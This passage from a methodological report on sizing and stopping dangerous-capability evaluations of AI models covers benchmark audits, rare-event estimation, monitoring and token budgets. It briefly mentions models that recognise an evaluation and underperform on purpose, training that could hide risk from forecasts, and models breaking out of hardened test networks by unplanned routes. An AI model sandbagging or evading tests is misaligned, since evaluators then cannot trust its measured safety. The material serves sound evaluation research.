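Single replies to short prompts cost far less to test than network attacks, so an evaluator may be able to afford the lower rows when testing a chatbot but not an agent.

### Why stopping early saves so little

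These numbers are also minimums for sequential rules, as the 90 clean trials are in the running example. Each clean trial adds the same small amount of evidence, so a sequential rule can't clear a model early. With a threshold of 0.1%, a model that shows the behaviour at exactly that rate still has a 22% chance of never showing it in the first 1,500 trials, halfway through the plan.

Wald's test still needs fewer trials than a fixed plan that tolerates a few successes, but both need about ten times as many when the rates fall tenfold.

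A success can end the test at once. If the plan requires 2,995 clean trials, the first success rules out a verdict of "absent", and a model with a 1% success rate will produce one after about 100 trials on average. One success justifies a verdict of "present" only if the acceptable rate is very low. To keep false alarms to 10%, that rate must be about 28 times lower than the danger threshold, or 0.0035% in this case. Scoring mistakes could easily be more common than that, so the evaluator should check the transcript and try to reproduce the success before declaring the behaviour present.

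### The rate below which a clean sheet proves too little

Kaur calculates how far a clean sheet can shift an evaluator's beliefs. Let r be the acceptable rate divided by the danger threshold. Kaur's examples use r = 1/2, because safety reports often claim to have halved a rate of harm. The likelihood ratio after n clean trials is

Λ_0 = ((1 − p_D) / (1 − r × p_D))^n ≈ e^(−n × p_D × (1 − r))

With 520 prompts, a danger threshold of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, Λ_0 is 0.77. Seeing no instances of the behaviour therefore lowers the odds of danger by only 23%.

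To declare the behaviour absent, the evaluator needs Λ_0 to fall to a cut-off τ, which depends on the loss ratio and the prior odds. If N is the largest affordable number of trials, the lowest danger threshold at which this is possible is

p_min ≈ −ln(τ) / (N × (1 − r))

With 100,000 trials and r = 1/2, p_min is about 0.0014% for an evaluator who wants to halve the odds of danger, and about 0.009% for one who wants to divide them by 100. The running example has a budget of 300 trials and r = 1/5, and a cut-off of 1/100 is reasonable, so p_min is about 1.9%. This means 300 trials can be enough for a verdict of "absent" at a 5% threshold, but not at 1%.

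When a behaviour's rate is below p_min, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence. Kaur does not claim that the rate of any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below p_min, because nobody has good measurements of these rates.

### When one success outweighs a clean sheet

If exactly one of the n trials succeeds, the likelihood ratio is

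Λ_1 = (1/r) × ((1 − p_D) / (1 − r × p_D))^(n − 1)

The success multiplies the odds of danger by 1/r, and the failures pull them back down. One success and a clean sheet shift the odds by equal factors when the danger threshold is about

ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r))

For 520 prompts and r = 1/2, this crossing point is 0.13%. The table shows how each result changes the odds of danger.

| Danger threshold | Clean sheet in 520 trials | One success in 520 trials |
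|---|---|---|
| 1% | divides the odds by 13.7 | divides the odds by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | divides by 3.7 | divides by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | divides by 1.3 | multiplies by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | divides by 1.03 | multiplies by 1.95 |
| 0.001% | divides by 1.003 | multiplies by 1.99 |

Kaur stresses that above the crossing point, zero successes are stronger evidence than one success, in reply to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. But in the top two rows, zero successes and one success both favour safety, because a model at the danger threshold would average 5.2 or 2.6 successes. A single success counts as evidence of danger only below about 0.27%, twice the crossing point.

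A success is also evidence that the model can produce the behaviour at all. If the evaluator's procedure wrongly reports a success 1% of the time, a reproduced success is 100 times as likely from a model that can produce the behaviour as from one that can't. When successes are rare, an evaluation with no successes is almost equally likely from both. Kaur warns against comparing this factor of 100 with Λ_0, because the two ratios compare different pairs of hypotheses.

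### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur then applied these calculations to the eight test suites mentioned earlier, four of which appear below. The third column gives the chance, estimated from 8,000 simulated comparisons, of detecting that one model's rate of harmful responses is half another's.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Chance of a clean sheet at a 1% rate | Chance of a clean sheet at a 0.1% rate |
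|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | almost 0% | 12.2% |

An 80% chance of detecting the fall would take about 3,700 prompts per model. At a higher harm rate of 8%, half of the suites are large enough to give that chance. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A developer whose model gives no harmful responses on AdvBench can claim a rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

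The audit covers the size of the suites, not their quality. Kaur assumed the rates of harm, and the number of prompts was the only figure specific to each suite. The suites at the two extremes of the table don't test for harmful output. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too often.

Kaur's limit also rests on assumptions about the trials:

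- The trials are roughly independent. Many suites generate their prompts from a few templates, which makes a clean sheet less informative than the formulas suggest (a later section covers correlated trials).
- The scoring rule stays the same. A more sensitive rule that also counts partial successes raises the measured rate and may lift a behaviour above the limit.
- The prompts represent real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't reveal how well the benchmarks represent attackers.

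### Better elicitation

An evaluator can avoid the limit by making each trial more informative. Suppose a test procedure succeeds with probability q_D on a dangerous model and q_S on an acceptable one. Each failure multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q_D)/(1 − q_S). In Kaur's illustration, q_D is 90% and q_S is 10%, so one failure divides the odds by 9 and three failures divide them by 729. With ordinary prompts that succeed at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same ninefold reduction would take about 4,400 trials without a success.

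The gap between the two probabilities matters more than a high success rate. If the procedure succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures divide the odds that the model is dangerous by only 7.6, which is less than a single failure of the better procedure would.

A 90% success rate is plausible only for a whole campaign, in which testers spend hours or days adapting their prompts. Such a campaign counts as one trial, because a team that starts with a mistaken idea may send a hundred prompts that all fail for the same reason. For a second trial, another team has to start from scratch without the first team's notes. Even then, teams with similar training may overlook the same approach, so a second failure would add less evidence than the formula implies.

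To measure q_D, the evaluator needs a positive control, which is a reference model of the kind described earlier. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. If the procedure succeeds in five campaigns out of five on the control, the lower 95% confidence limit for q_D is still only 55%. At that limit, and with q_S still at 10%, each failed campaign against the model under test only halves the odds that it is dangerous, so dividing those odds by 100 takes seven failed campaigns instead of three. The control may also be easier to elicit than the model under test, especially if the latter can recognise an evaluation and underperform on purpose.

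### Importance sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Importance sampling makes a rare behaviour common during the test, then corrects the estimate. The evaluator draws outputs from an altered model and gives each success a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a success. The average weighted score is an unbiased estimate of the original success rate, provided the altered model can produce everything the original can.

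In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built their altered models by shifting the internal activations of five safety-trained models away from refusal. To stop the weights from varying too much, they then mixed in the original model's predictions or switched back to the original after the opening words. The test used 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

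Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples at that rate would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. The rates were also very sensitive to wording. One innocuous rephrasing raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, so a low rate for one prompt is weak evidence that similar prompts also have low rates.

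The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators often lack, and an automated judge that scores answers correctly. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. An agent may write thousands of words in one run, and each word multiplies the run's weight by another factor, so the weights would probably become very unstable. The accuracy check also left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the rarest behaviours.

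### Searching for the inputs that cause failures

The evaluator can instead sample inputs that are more likely to trigger the behaviour. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this for errors on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. The errors clustered strongly, with the fraction 2/7 accounting for about 82% of a model's mistakes on one problem about juggling balls. The method starts by choosing names and numbers at random, then repeatedly shifts toward those that appeared in failures. It reached the same precision as random sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs.

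That figure is a best case, and the gain for another model on another problem was between 4 and 16 times. The method learns only from failures, so if the first batch contains none, it keeps sampling at random. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures, which are the cases most like an evaluation that finds no failures.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, earlier tried to estimate much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used tiny language models so that they could find the true values from about four billion random inputs, and they limited each method to the compute needed for 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and reads the probability from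 its tail. However, before comparing the methods, they adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, without that adjustment, the input searches often found no triggering input for the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. An evaluator who takes that zero to mean the behaviour is absent repeats the clean-sheet mistake. Parulekar and Liu also found that their own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, but that an older one did better when underestimates were much worse, because it tended to overestimate.

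A rare event is easier to reach in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the most extreme tenth or so of their results, generate new prompts close to the ones that produced them, and repeat. If each of four stages has a probability of 1/10, the final event has a probability of 1/10,000. They estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers without access to the models' weights, in some cases with only 200 runs.

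This method needs a graded score, such as the length of the answer. For a network attack, the evaluator could count the stages completed, but the method would miss a model that either fails early or completes every stage. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from random numbers, and they caution against treating the resulting probabilities as rates in real use.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

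In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that have not yet happened. They replace each prompt's pass-or-fail result with its elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response to that prompt. This probability can be informative even if every sampled reply was harmless. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. These scores usually lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed them. They extend the line to estimate the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of prompts.

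Suppose the worst prompt in a set has probability p of eliciting the behaviour, and −ln p halves whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. If p is 0.03% for 100 prompts, it would be about 2% for 1,000, about 14% for 10,000 and about 37% for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply containing a key term, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

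*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later tested forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The paper identifies two causes of low forecasts. The line may bend upward beyond the observed scores, or real use may include a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks. No forecasting method can correct for the missing prompts if the common ones provide no information about them.

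Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. They acknowledge that this training may lower the measured risk without making the model safer, for example if the model leaks the password later in its reply. The model did not do this in their check.

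Angell and colleagues had more success forecasting from their own estimates, but their test was easier. They randomly divided 7,725 rephrased requests into an evaluation set and a "deployment" set only about twice as large, so versions of the same request could appear in both. A high forecast is a good reason to keep testing or strengthen safeguards, but a low one is not enough for a verdict of "absent", since the evaluation may lack the prompts most likely to cause harm.

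### Bounding behaviours that nobody has seen

Evaluators often read transcripts for many kinds of dangerous behaviour at once. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, derive an upper limit for the most probable behaviour that has not yet appeared. If the evaluator has a list of M possible behaviours, a simple limit after n trials is

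ln(M/α) / n

This is the rule of three with a correction for the number of behaviours on the list. With 50 behaviours and a 1% limit on the chance of error, lowering the upper bound on each behaviour's rate to 5% takes 171 trials, compared with 93 for a single behaviour. The increase is small because each trial tests for all 50 behaviours, which is not the case with separate task families.

Colombi and colleagues prove that if the list has no known length, no useful limit can depend only on n and α. The evaluator can still calculate a useful limit from the average number of different behaviours observed per trial, provided that the true average is finite. This limit shrinks roughly in proportion to ln(n)/n, somewhat more slowly than the limit from the rule of three.

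One proposed rule is to keep sampling until the limit on an unseen behaviour's probability falls below a chosen threshold. With the simple formula, the evaluator knows the stopping point in advance, so the guarantee holds. A limit calculated from the results is less secure, because the evaluator would check it after every trial, while the proof covers only a single sample size fixed in advance. The limit also applies to each unseen behaviour separately. A thousand independent behaviours with a probability of 0.01% each would together affect almost 10% of runs.

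### Monitoring after release

A released model may handle more conversations in a day than an evaluator could run in a year. Drug regulators have long dealt with side effects too rare for clinical trials to detect, and vaccine monitoring is a good template for a sequential alarm. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink combines health records from several medical organisations. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* dates the Datalink's near-real-time monitoring to 2005.

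A common method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Wald's test compares the normal rate of an illness with one specific higher rate, but nobody knows in advance how much a harmful vaccine would raise it. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, MaxSPRT uses whichever higher rate best fits the data at each look. If investigators expected μ cases by now and have seen c, the log-likelihood ratio for simple counts is

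c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. The investigators raise an alarm as soon as this exceeds a critical value. Choosing the best-fitting rate each time favours an alarm, so Wald's boundaries no longer guarantee the error rate. The investigators instead calculate the critical value beforehand from the number of looks, the expected counts and the permitted false-alarm probability.

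Suppose an AI developer scans ten million conversations a month for a dangerous behaviour and expects one false report a month. With monthly looks for six months and a 5% limit on false alarms, a critical value of 2.5 gives this rule:

| Month | Reports expected so far | Reports that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 6 | 6 | 13 |

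The chance of a false alarm over the six months is 4.3%. If the behaviour raises the true rate to three reports a month, the alarm goes off within three months about 73% of the time.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how Brown and colleagues tested MaxSPRT on records from about eight million insured people. The method detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs chosen as harmless controls. A developer could test a monitoring system in the same way by planting examples of the behaviour among ordinary conversations.

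The method depends on an accurate expected count. In early work for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the reverse of what earlier studies had suggested. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in the recorded seizure rates, which were probably due to improved data collection. A new detection tool or a change in users could mislead an AI developer in the same way. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* adds that the usual methods assume results from earlier looks stay fixed. That assumption would not hold if the developer rescored old conversations.

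An alarm is a reason to investigate. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* reports monthly tests, with further analyses after each statistical signal. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because the test assumes at the start that nothing is wrong and can detect only what the developer's tools recognise.

Monitoring also comes too late if the first success could be catastrophic. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live prompts, which could reveal that a model is getting close to a dangerous behaviour before it happens.

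## Dividing a fixed compute budget

The sample size of an evaluation is the number of trials, but its cost depends on the number of tokens used. One stopping rule ends each trial, usually when the model succeeds or reaches its token budget. Another ends the series of trials once the results support a verdict. Shorter trials let evaluators run more of them for the same money, but may also lower the success rate they are trying to measure.

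### How many tokens a trial needs

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more, and that some tasks took up to 50 million. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", a simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, although its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14.

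The time a person needs for a task gives a rough first estimate of the token budget. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each of 289 software and cyber tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and it may not apply in other fields.

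Extra tokens don't always help much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

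To check whether a budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the success rate y is still rising at the limit B:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Some evaluators treat growth in the success rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak. This check is uninformative when no run has succeeded, because the curve is flat at zero whether the model is incapable or has too few tokens. The evaluator can instead plot partial progress, such as how many of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" the model completed.

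A low limit can still be useful for measuring trends. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI caps its trend measurements at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable, and because the newest models would otherwise solve nearly every task. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, so these measurements are a poor basis for declaring a capability absent.

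### What a cut-off run reveals

If a model reaches a 10-million-token limit without succeeding, the evaluator doesn't know whether it would have succeeded with 50 million. Statisticians call such a result censored. If the claim being tested allows 50 million tokens, the evaluator can't score the run as a failure.

Suppose the running example's thresholds of 1% and 5% apply to runs of 50 million tokens, but the evaluator stops every run at 10 million. If a quarter of the successes would have come by then, the evaluator has to distinguish success rates of 0.25% and 1.25%. Reducing the odds of danger by a factor of 100 then takes 458 clean trials instead of 112. The short runs would use fewer tokens in total, 4.6 billion against 5.6 billion. But if none of the successes would have come by 10 million tokens, 458 clean runs provide no evidence. The evaluator therefore needs to know when successes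 usually occur, and could learn this from full-length runs of a reference model, for example.

How a run ended helps show whether more tokens might have changed the result. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run early if a separate model judged that three answers in a row were essentially the same. When models received feedback on their answers, 39% of unsuccessful runs on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 1% did, and nearly all the other unsuccessful runs ended because the model repeated its answer.

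A run may stall only because the elicitation was weak. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) gave one model up to six hours to design electronic circuits at five levels of reasoning effort. At the lowest level, in every run that was unsuccessful after six hours, the model had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour. At the highest level, the share of designs that passed rose by another 10 percentage points after the second hour.

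Runs stopped by technical faults are a separate case. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs on AISI's hardened network before an unrelated infrastructure problem halted the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI reported success "in every completed run", which is fair if the fault didn't depend on how the run was going. If the model's actions crashed the system, excluding the run could bias the result. The plan should state which faults permit a replacement run, and someone who doesn't know how the run was going should apply the rule.

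### Thirty short runs or ten long ones

A budget of 300 million tokens covers 30 runs of 10 million or 10 runs of 30 million. Suppose a task needs 30 million tokens, and a run of that length has a 20% chance of success. The 30 short runs would all fail. The chance of at least one success in the 10 long runs is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

The next table shows how this comparison changes if some successes come sooner. The success rate within 30 million tokens is 20% throughout.

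| Success rate within 10 million tokens | Chance of a success in 30 short runs | Chance of a success in 10 long runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 89% |
| 5% | 79% | 89% |
| 7.2% | 89% | 89% |
| 10% | 96% | 89% |

The short runs have the higher chance of detection if more than about 7.2% of them succeed. An evaluator who doesn't know which row applies should choose the long runs. Every long run includes its own first 10 million tokens, so the chance of detection is 89% in all four rows, but it ranges from 0% to 96% for the short runs.

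McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. The table gives the total budget at which the ten short runs overtook the long one, and the average success rates at the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | about 23,000 | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | about 219,000 | 42% | 61% |
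| TerminalBench | 5 to 10 million | 66% | 72% |
| FrontierMath | 9 to 10 million | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23 to 30 million | 67% | 70% |

Short runs did best on questions that a model can answer without tools. Dangerous cyber tasks are more like the last three benchmarks, where the model has to build up a working solution during a run. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten runs than with one.

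Very long runs become wasteful. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. At first, several improved faster in a single run than they would have with repeated fresh starts, but by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly than with fresh starts. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) used language models to search for control programs and found that runs of 10 to 20 rounds were close to the best division of the budget. Runs of 1 or 30 rounds did clearly worse.

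The security company Irregular proposes choosing a run length for cyber tasks by calculating the average number of tokens used per success at several token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that this number should fall as longer runs begin to succeed, then rise as more tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. In the bottom row of the first table, a success takes about 100 million tokens with short runs and 150 million with long ones. The calculation requires some successes, so for an untried capability the evaluator has to rely on a reference model or an easier version of the task.

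In the running example, neither way of dividing the 300 million tokens can support a verdict of "absent". With a 1% limit on misses, ten clean runs of 30 million tokens rule out only success rates above 37%. Thirty clean runs of 10 million rule out rates above 14%, but only for an attacker limited to 10 million tokens. Ruling out a 5% success rate at 30 million tokens takes at least 90 runs, or 2.7 billion tokens. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives a price of $85 per 100 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, at which those runs would cost about $2,300.

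### Screening before the deep runs

An evaluator with many tasks can start with short runs on all of them and save long runs for the tasks that remain in doubt. It makes sense to try each task once before repeating any. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) tested this approach on 164 programming problems with a small Llama model. With 164 attempts in total, trying each problem once solved 64% of the problems, while making eight attempts at a problem before moving on solved 11%.

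An evaluator can count a success in the screen as a success in the full evaluation, since a model that finishes within 10 million tokens would also have finished within 30 million. But the evaluator can't conclude from a failure that the model is unable to do the task without knowing how often capable models fail the screen.

Suppose there are ten task families, and a family counts as dangerous if at least 20% of 30-million-token runs succeed. Clearing one family with a 1% limit on misses takes 21 clean runs, or 630 million tokens. The evaluator could screen first, looking for a milestone such as gaining control of the first machine. Tests on reference models suggest that a model at the danger threshold reaches it in 40% of 10-million-token runs, and a harmless model in 5%. The plan has two stages:

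1. Run ten short trials on each family, and clear the family if none reaches the milestone. A model at the danger threshold gets through with probability 0.6^10, or 0.6%.
2. If any trial does reach it, run up to 25 new trials of 30 million tokens, and clear the family only if none succeeds. A model at the danger threshold gets through this stage with probability 0.8^25, or 0.4%.

The total miss probability is 0.98%. A harmless model that never completes the task has a 40% chance of needing the second stage, so it uses about 400 million tokens per family on average, 36% fewer than without the screen.

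The saving depends on the 40% figure. If the true figure were 20%, the screen alone would miss a dangerous family 11% of the time. Models may also bypass the milestone. Both Astra models broke into AISI's hardened network by routes that AISI had not planted, and a screen based on one expected route could overlook such an attack. The evaluator should therefore also send a random sample of the families that showed no milestone to the second stage.

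When there isn't enough compute to test every doubtful family, the evaluator should also consider how much harm each could do. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) treats the choice of which scenarios to rerun as a way to find the most consequential failures within a fixed budget. If a family's compute runs out before its second stage is complete, its verdict is "inconclusive".

### When another trial is worth its price

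The loss-ratio rule picks the verdict with the lower expected loss, given the evidence so far. To decide whether to continue, the evaluator weighs the compute another trial would use against the expected reduction in loss from a wrong verdict. A trial can reduce that loss only if its result might change the verdict.

Suppose a false alarm costs $1 million, a miss costs $100 million, and the evaluator begins with even odds between success rates of 1% and 5%. After 112 clean trials, the probability of danger is 0.98%. Declaring the capability absent has an expected loss of $976,000, slightly less than the $990,000 for declaring it present. The value of trial 113 follows in three steps:

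1. The trial succeeds with probability 1.04%, averaged over the two possible success rates.
2. A success would raise the probability of danger to 4.7%. The expected loss would then be $4.70 million for "absent" and $0.95 million for "present", so changing the verdict would save $3.75 million. A failure would leave the verdict at "absent" and save nothing.
3. The expected saving is 1.04% of $3.75 million, or about $38,900.

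The trial is well worth running at $168. The decision should also account for the delay, which may matter more than the token bill.

An evaluator who looks only one trial ahead can stop too soon. After 151 trials without a success, a single success would no longer change the verdict of "absent", so the next trial has no value on its own. But that verdict still carries an expected loss of $197,000, and two successes in the next 40 trials would be enough to reverse it. A batch of 40 would cost $6,720 and reduce the expected loss by about $57,800. The evaluator should stop only when no batch within the remaining budget would reduce the expected loss by more than it costs.

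Further testing can't save more than the expected loss from the current verdict. After 300 clean trials that loss is about $420, enough to pay for only two or three more trials, which could not change the verdict. These figures depend on the assumed costs and prior odds. Any promised limit on misses still applies.

### Testing several capabilities

An evaluator who tests ten capabilities and declares all of them absent doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. As with task families, a capability that is present has at most a 1% chance of being declared absent by its own test, even if the results are correlated.

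If ten independent tests each have a 10% false-alarm probability, a model with none of the ten capabilities has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance to at most 10%, the Bonferroni correction would lower the limit for each test to 1%, which would increase the smallest fixed plan from 229 trials per capability to 344.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni. In its standard form, the evaluator sorts the ten p-values and concludes that at least one capability is present if the smallest is at most 1%, or the second smallest is at most 2%, and so on up to 10% for the largest. Two p-values of 1.8% would be enough, although neither would pass the Bonferroni test. The method is valid for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones, but it doesn't identify which capability is present.

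The limit on misses needs the correction described earlier if people will act on each verdict separately. For example, a company might remove its biological safeguards because of one "absent" verdict and its cyber safeguards because of another.

Testing in a fixed order can avoid this correction. *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) develops sequential tests of this kind and uses a related procedure to estimate the maximum safe dose of a treatment. An AI evaluator could look for the largest token budget at which a capability is still absent by testing budgets of 10, 30 and 100 million tokens in that order and stopping at the first one without an "absent" verdict. Each test can use the full 1%, because the evaluator can't miss the capability at any budget without also missing it at the smallest tested budget where it is present.

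### Testing successive versions of a model

Each version of a model needs its own trials. AISI notes that significant jumps in capability can happen without a new model release. In its tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Results from an older version can inform the prior odds for a newer one, but they don't count as trials of it.

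Repeated testing also gives a dangerous model more chances to pass. If a developer submits 20 versions, all at the danger threshold, and each test has a 1% miss probability, there is about an 18% chance that at least one version will pass. A developer who releases whichever version passes could therefore release a dangerous model by continuing to submit.

The evaluator can prevent this by spreading the 1% over all future versions. One way is to give version j a miss probability of 1% / (j × (j + 1)), because these amounts never add up to more than 1%. The first version gets 0.5%, the second 0.17% and the tenth 0.009%. The first version then needs at least 104 clean trials, the second 125 and the tenth 182.

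The token budget may have to grow as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. A limit that was high enough for last year's model may cut off this year's before it succeeds. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a related problem, in which tests detect only 10% of dangers beyond a certain level. As capabilities grow past that level, estimates fall further behind them, and evaluators may notice late, or not at all, that a system has crossed the danger threshold.

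### When the budget ends without a verdict

If the verdict is "inconclusive", the evaluator should also report the upper limit on the success rate that the results support, the token budget that limit applies to, and how many runs were cut off.

The developer can use the loss-ratio rule to decide provisionally how to treat the model in the meantime. If the evaluator starts with a 10% belief that the capability is present and then sees ten clean trials, that probability falls to about 7%. If a miss causes 100 times the loss of a false alarm, treating the model as dangerous until there is more evidence has a much lower expected loss.

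OpenAI took this approach with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that early results were too strong for the company to rule out the "Critical" level. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls, paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. It also kept testing Astra itself. It built a new benchmark from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and in expert-led tests Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections. The additional evidence led to the "Critical" rating in September.

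It is harder to persuade a developer to accept delays and restrictions after a small evaluation with no successes than when early evidence points toward danger. The developer and evaluator should therefore agree before the first trial which safeguards will apply if the result is inconclusive, and who will pay for more testing.

The stopping rule determines whether the old trials count toward a larger evaluation. With Wald's simpler boundaries or an e-process, the evaluator can continue from the current score. Extending a fixed plan requires a new error calculation that covers both stages. If the problem was the token limit, the evaluator can resume all the cut-off runs from saved copies, up to the new limit. Resuming only the promising ones and counting the rest as failures would understate the success rate at that limit.

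## Checking and reporting a stopped evaluation

The error limits in the earlier sections hold only if the trials are independent, the scores are correct and the test measures the same thing throughout. The table shows how three common faults change the error probabilities of a plan to run 240 trials and declare the capability present if at least five succeed.

| Fault | Misses at a 5% success rate | False alarms at 1% |
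|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66% | 9.5% |
| 24 runs on each of ten tasks, with a correlation of 0.1 | 8.7% | 18% |
| Grader scores 0.5% of failures as successes | 0.28% | 29% |
| Grader overlooks a fifth of successes | 3.5% | 4.5% |

### Correlated trials

Trials are correlated if results on the same task, or on prompts from the same template, tend to be alike. Kaur measures the damage with a standard formula called the design effect:

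1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of trials per task or template, and ρ is the correlation between results within the same task or template, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of trials.

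A dangerous model can then pass because the evaluator happened to choose tasks that it cannot do. A harmless one can fail because a single easy task supplies all five successes, which is at least simple to spot in the results. A clean sheet contains no such clue, so the evaluator has to take ρ from a reference model or assume a cautious value. The best remedy is to use more tasks with fewer runs of each. With ρ = 0.1, two runs on each of 120 tasks have an effective sample size of 218, compared with 73 for 24 runs on each of ten. (If the claim covers only the ten tasks tested, differences between tasks do not cause this problem.)

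Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for an exact confidence interval, because that number is only an approximation. The evaluator should calculate the exact interval from the actual counts and add a second interval based on a model of the correlation, such as the beta-binomial distribution used for the table.

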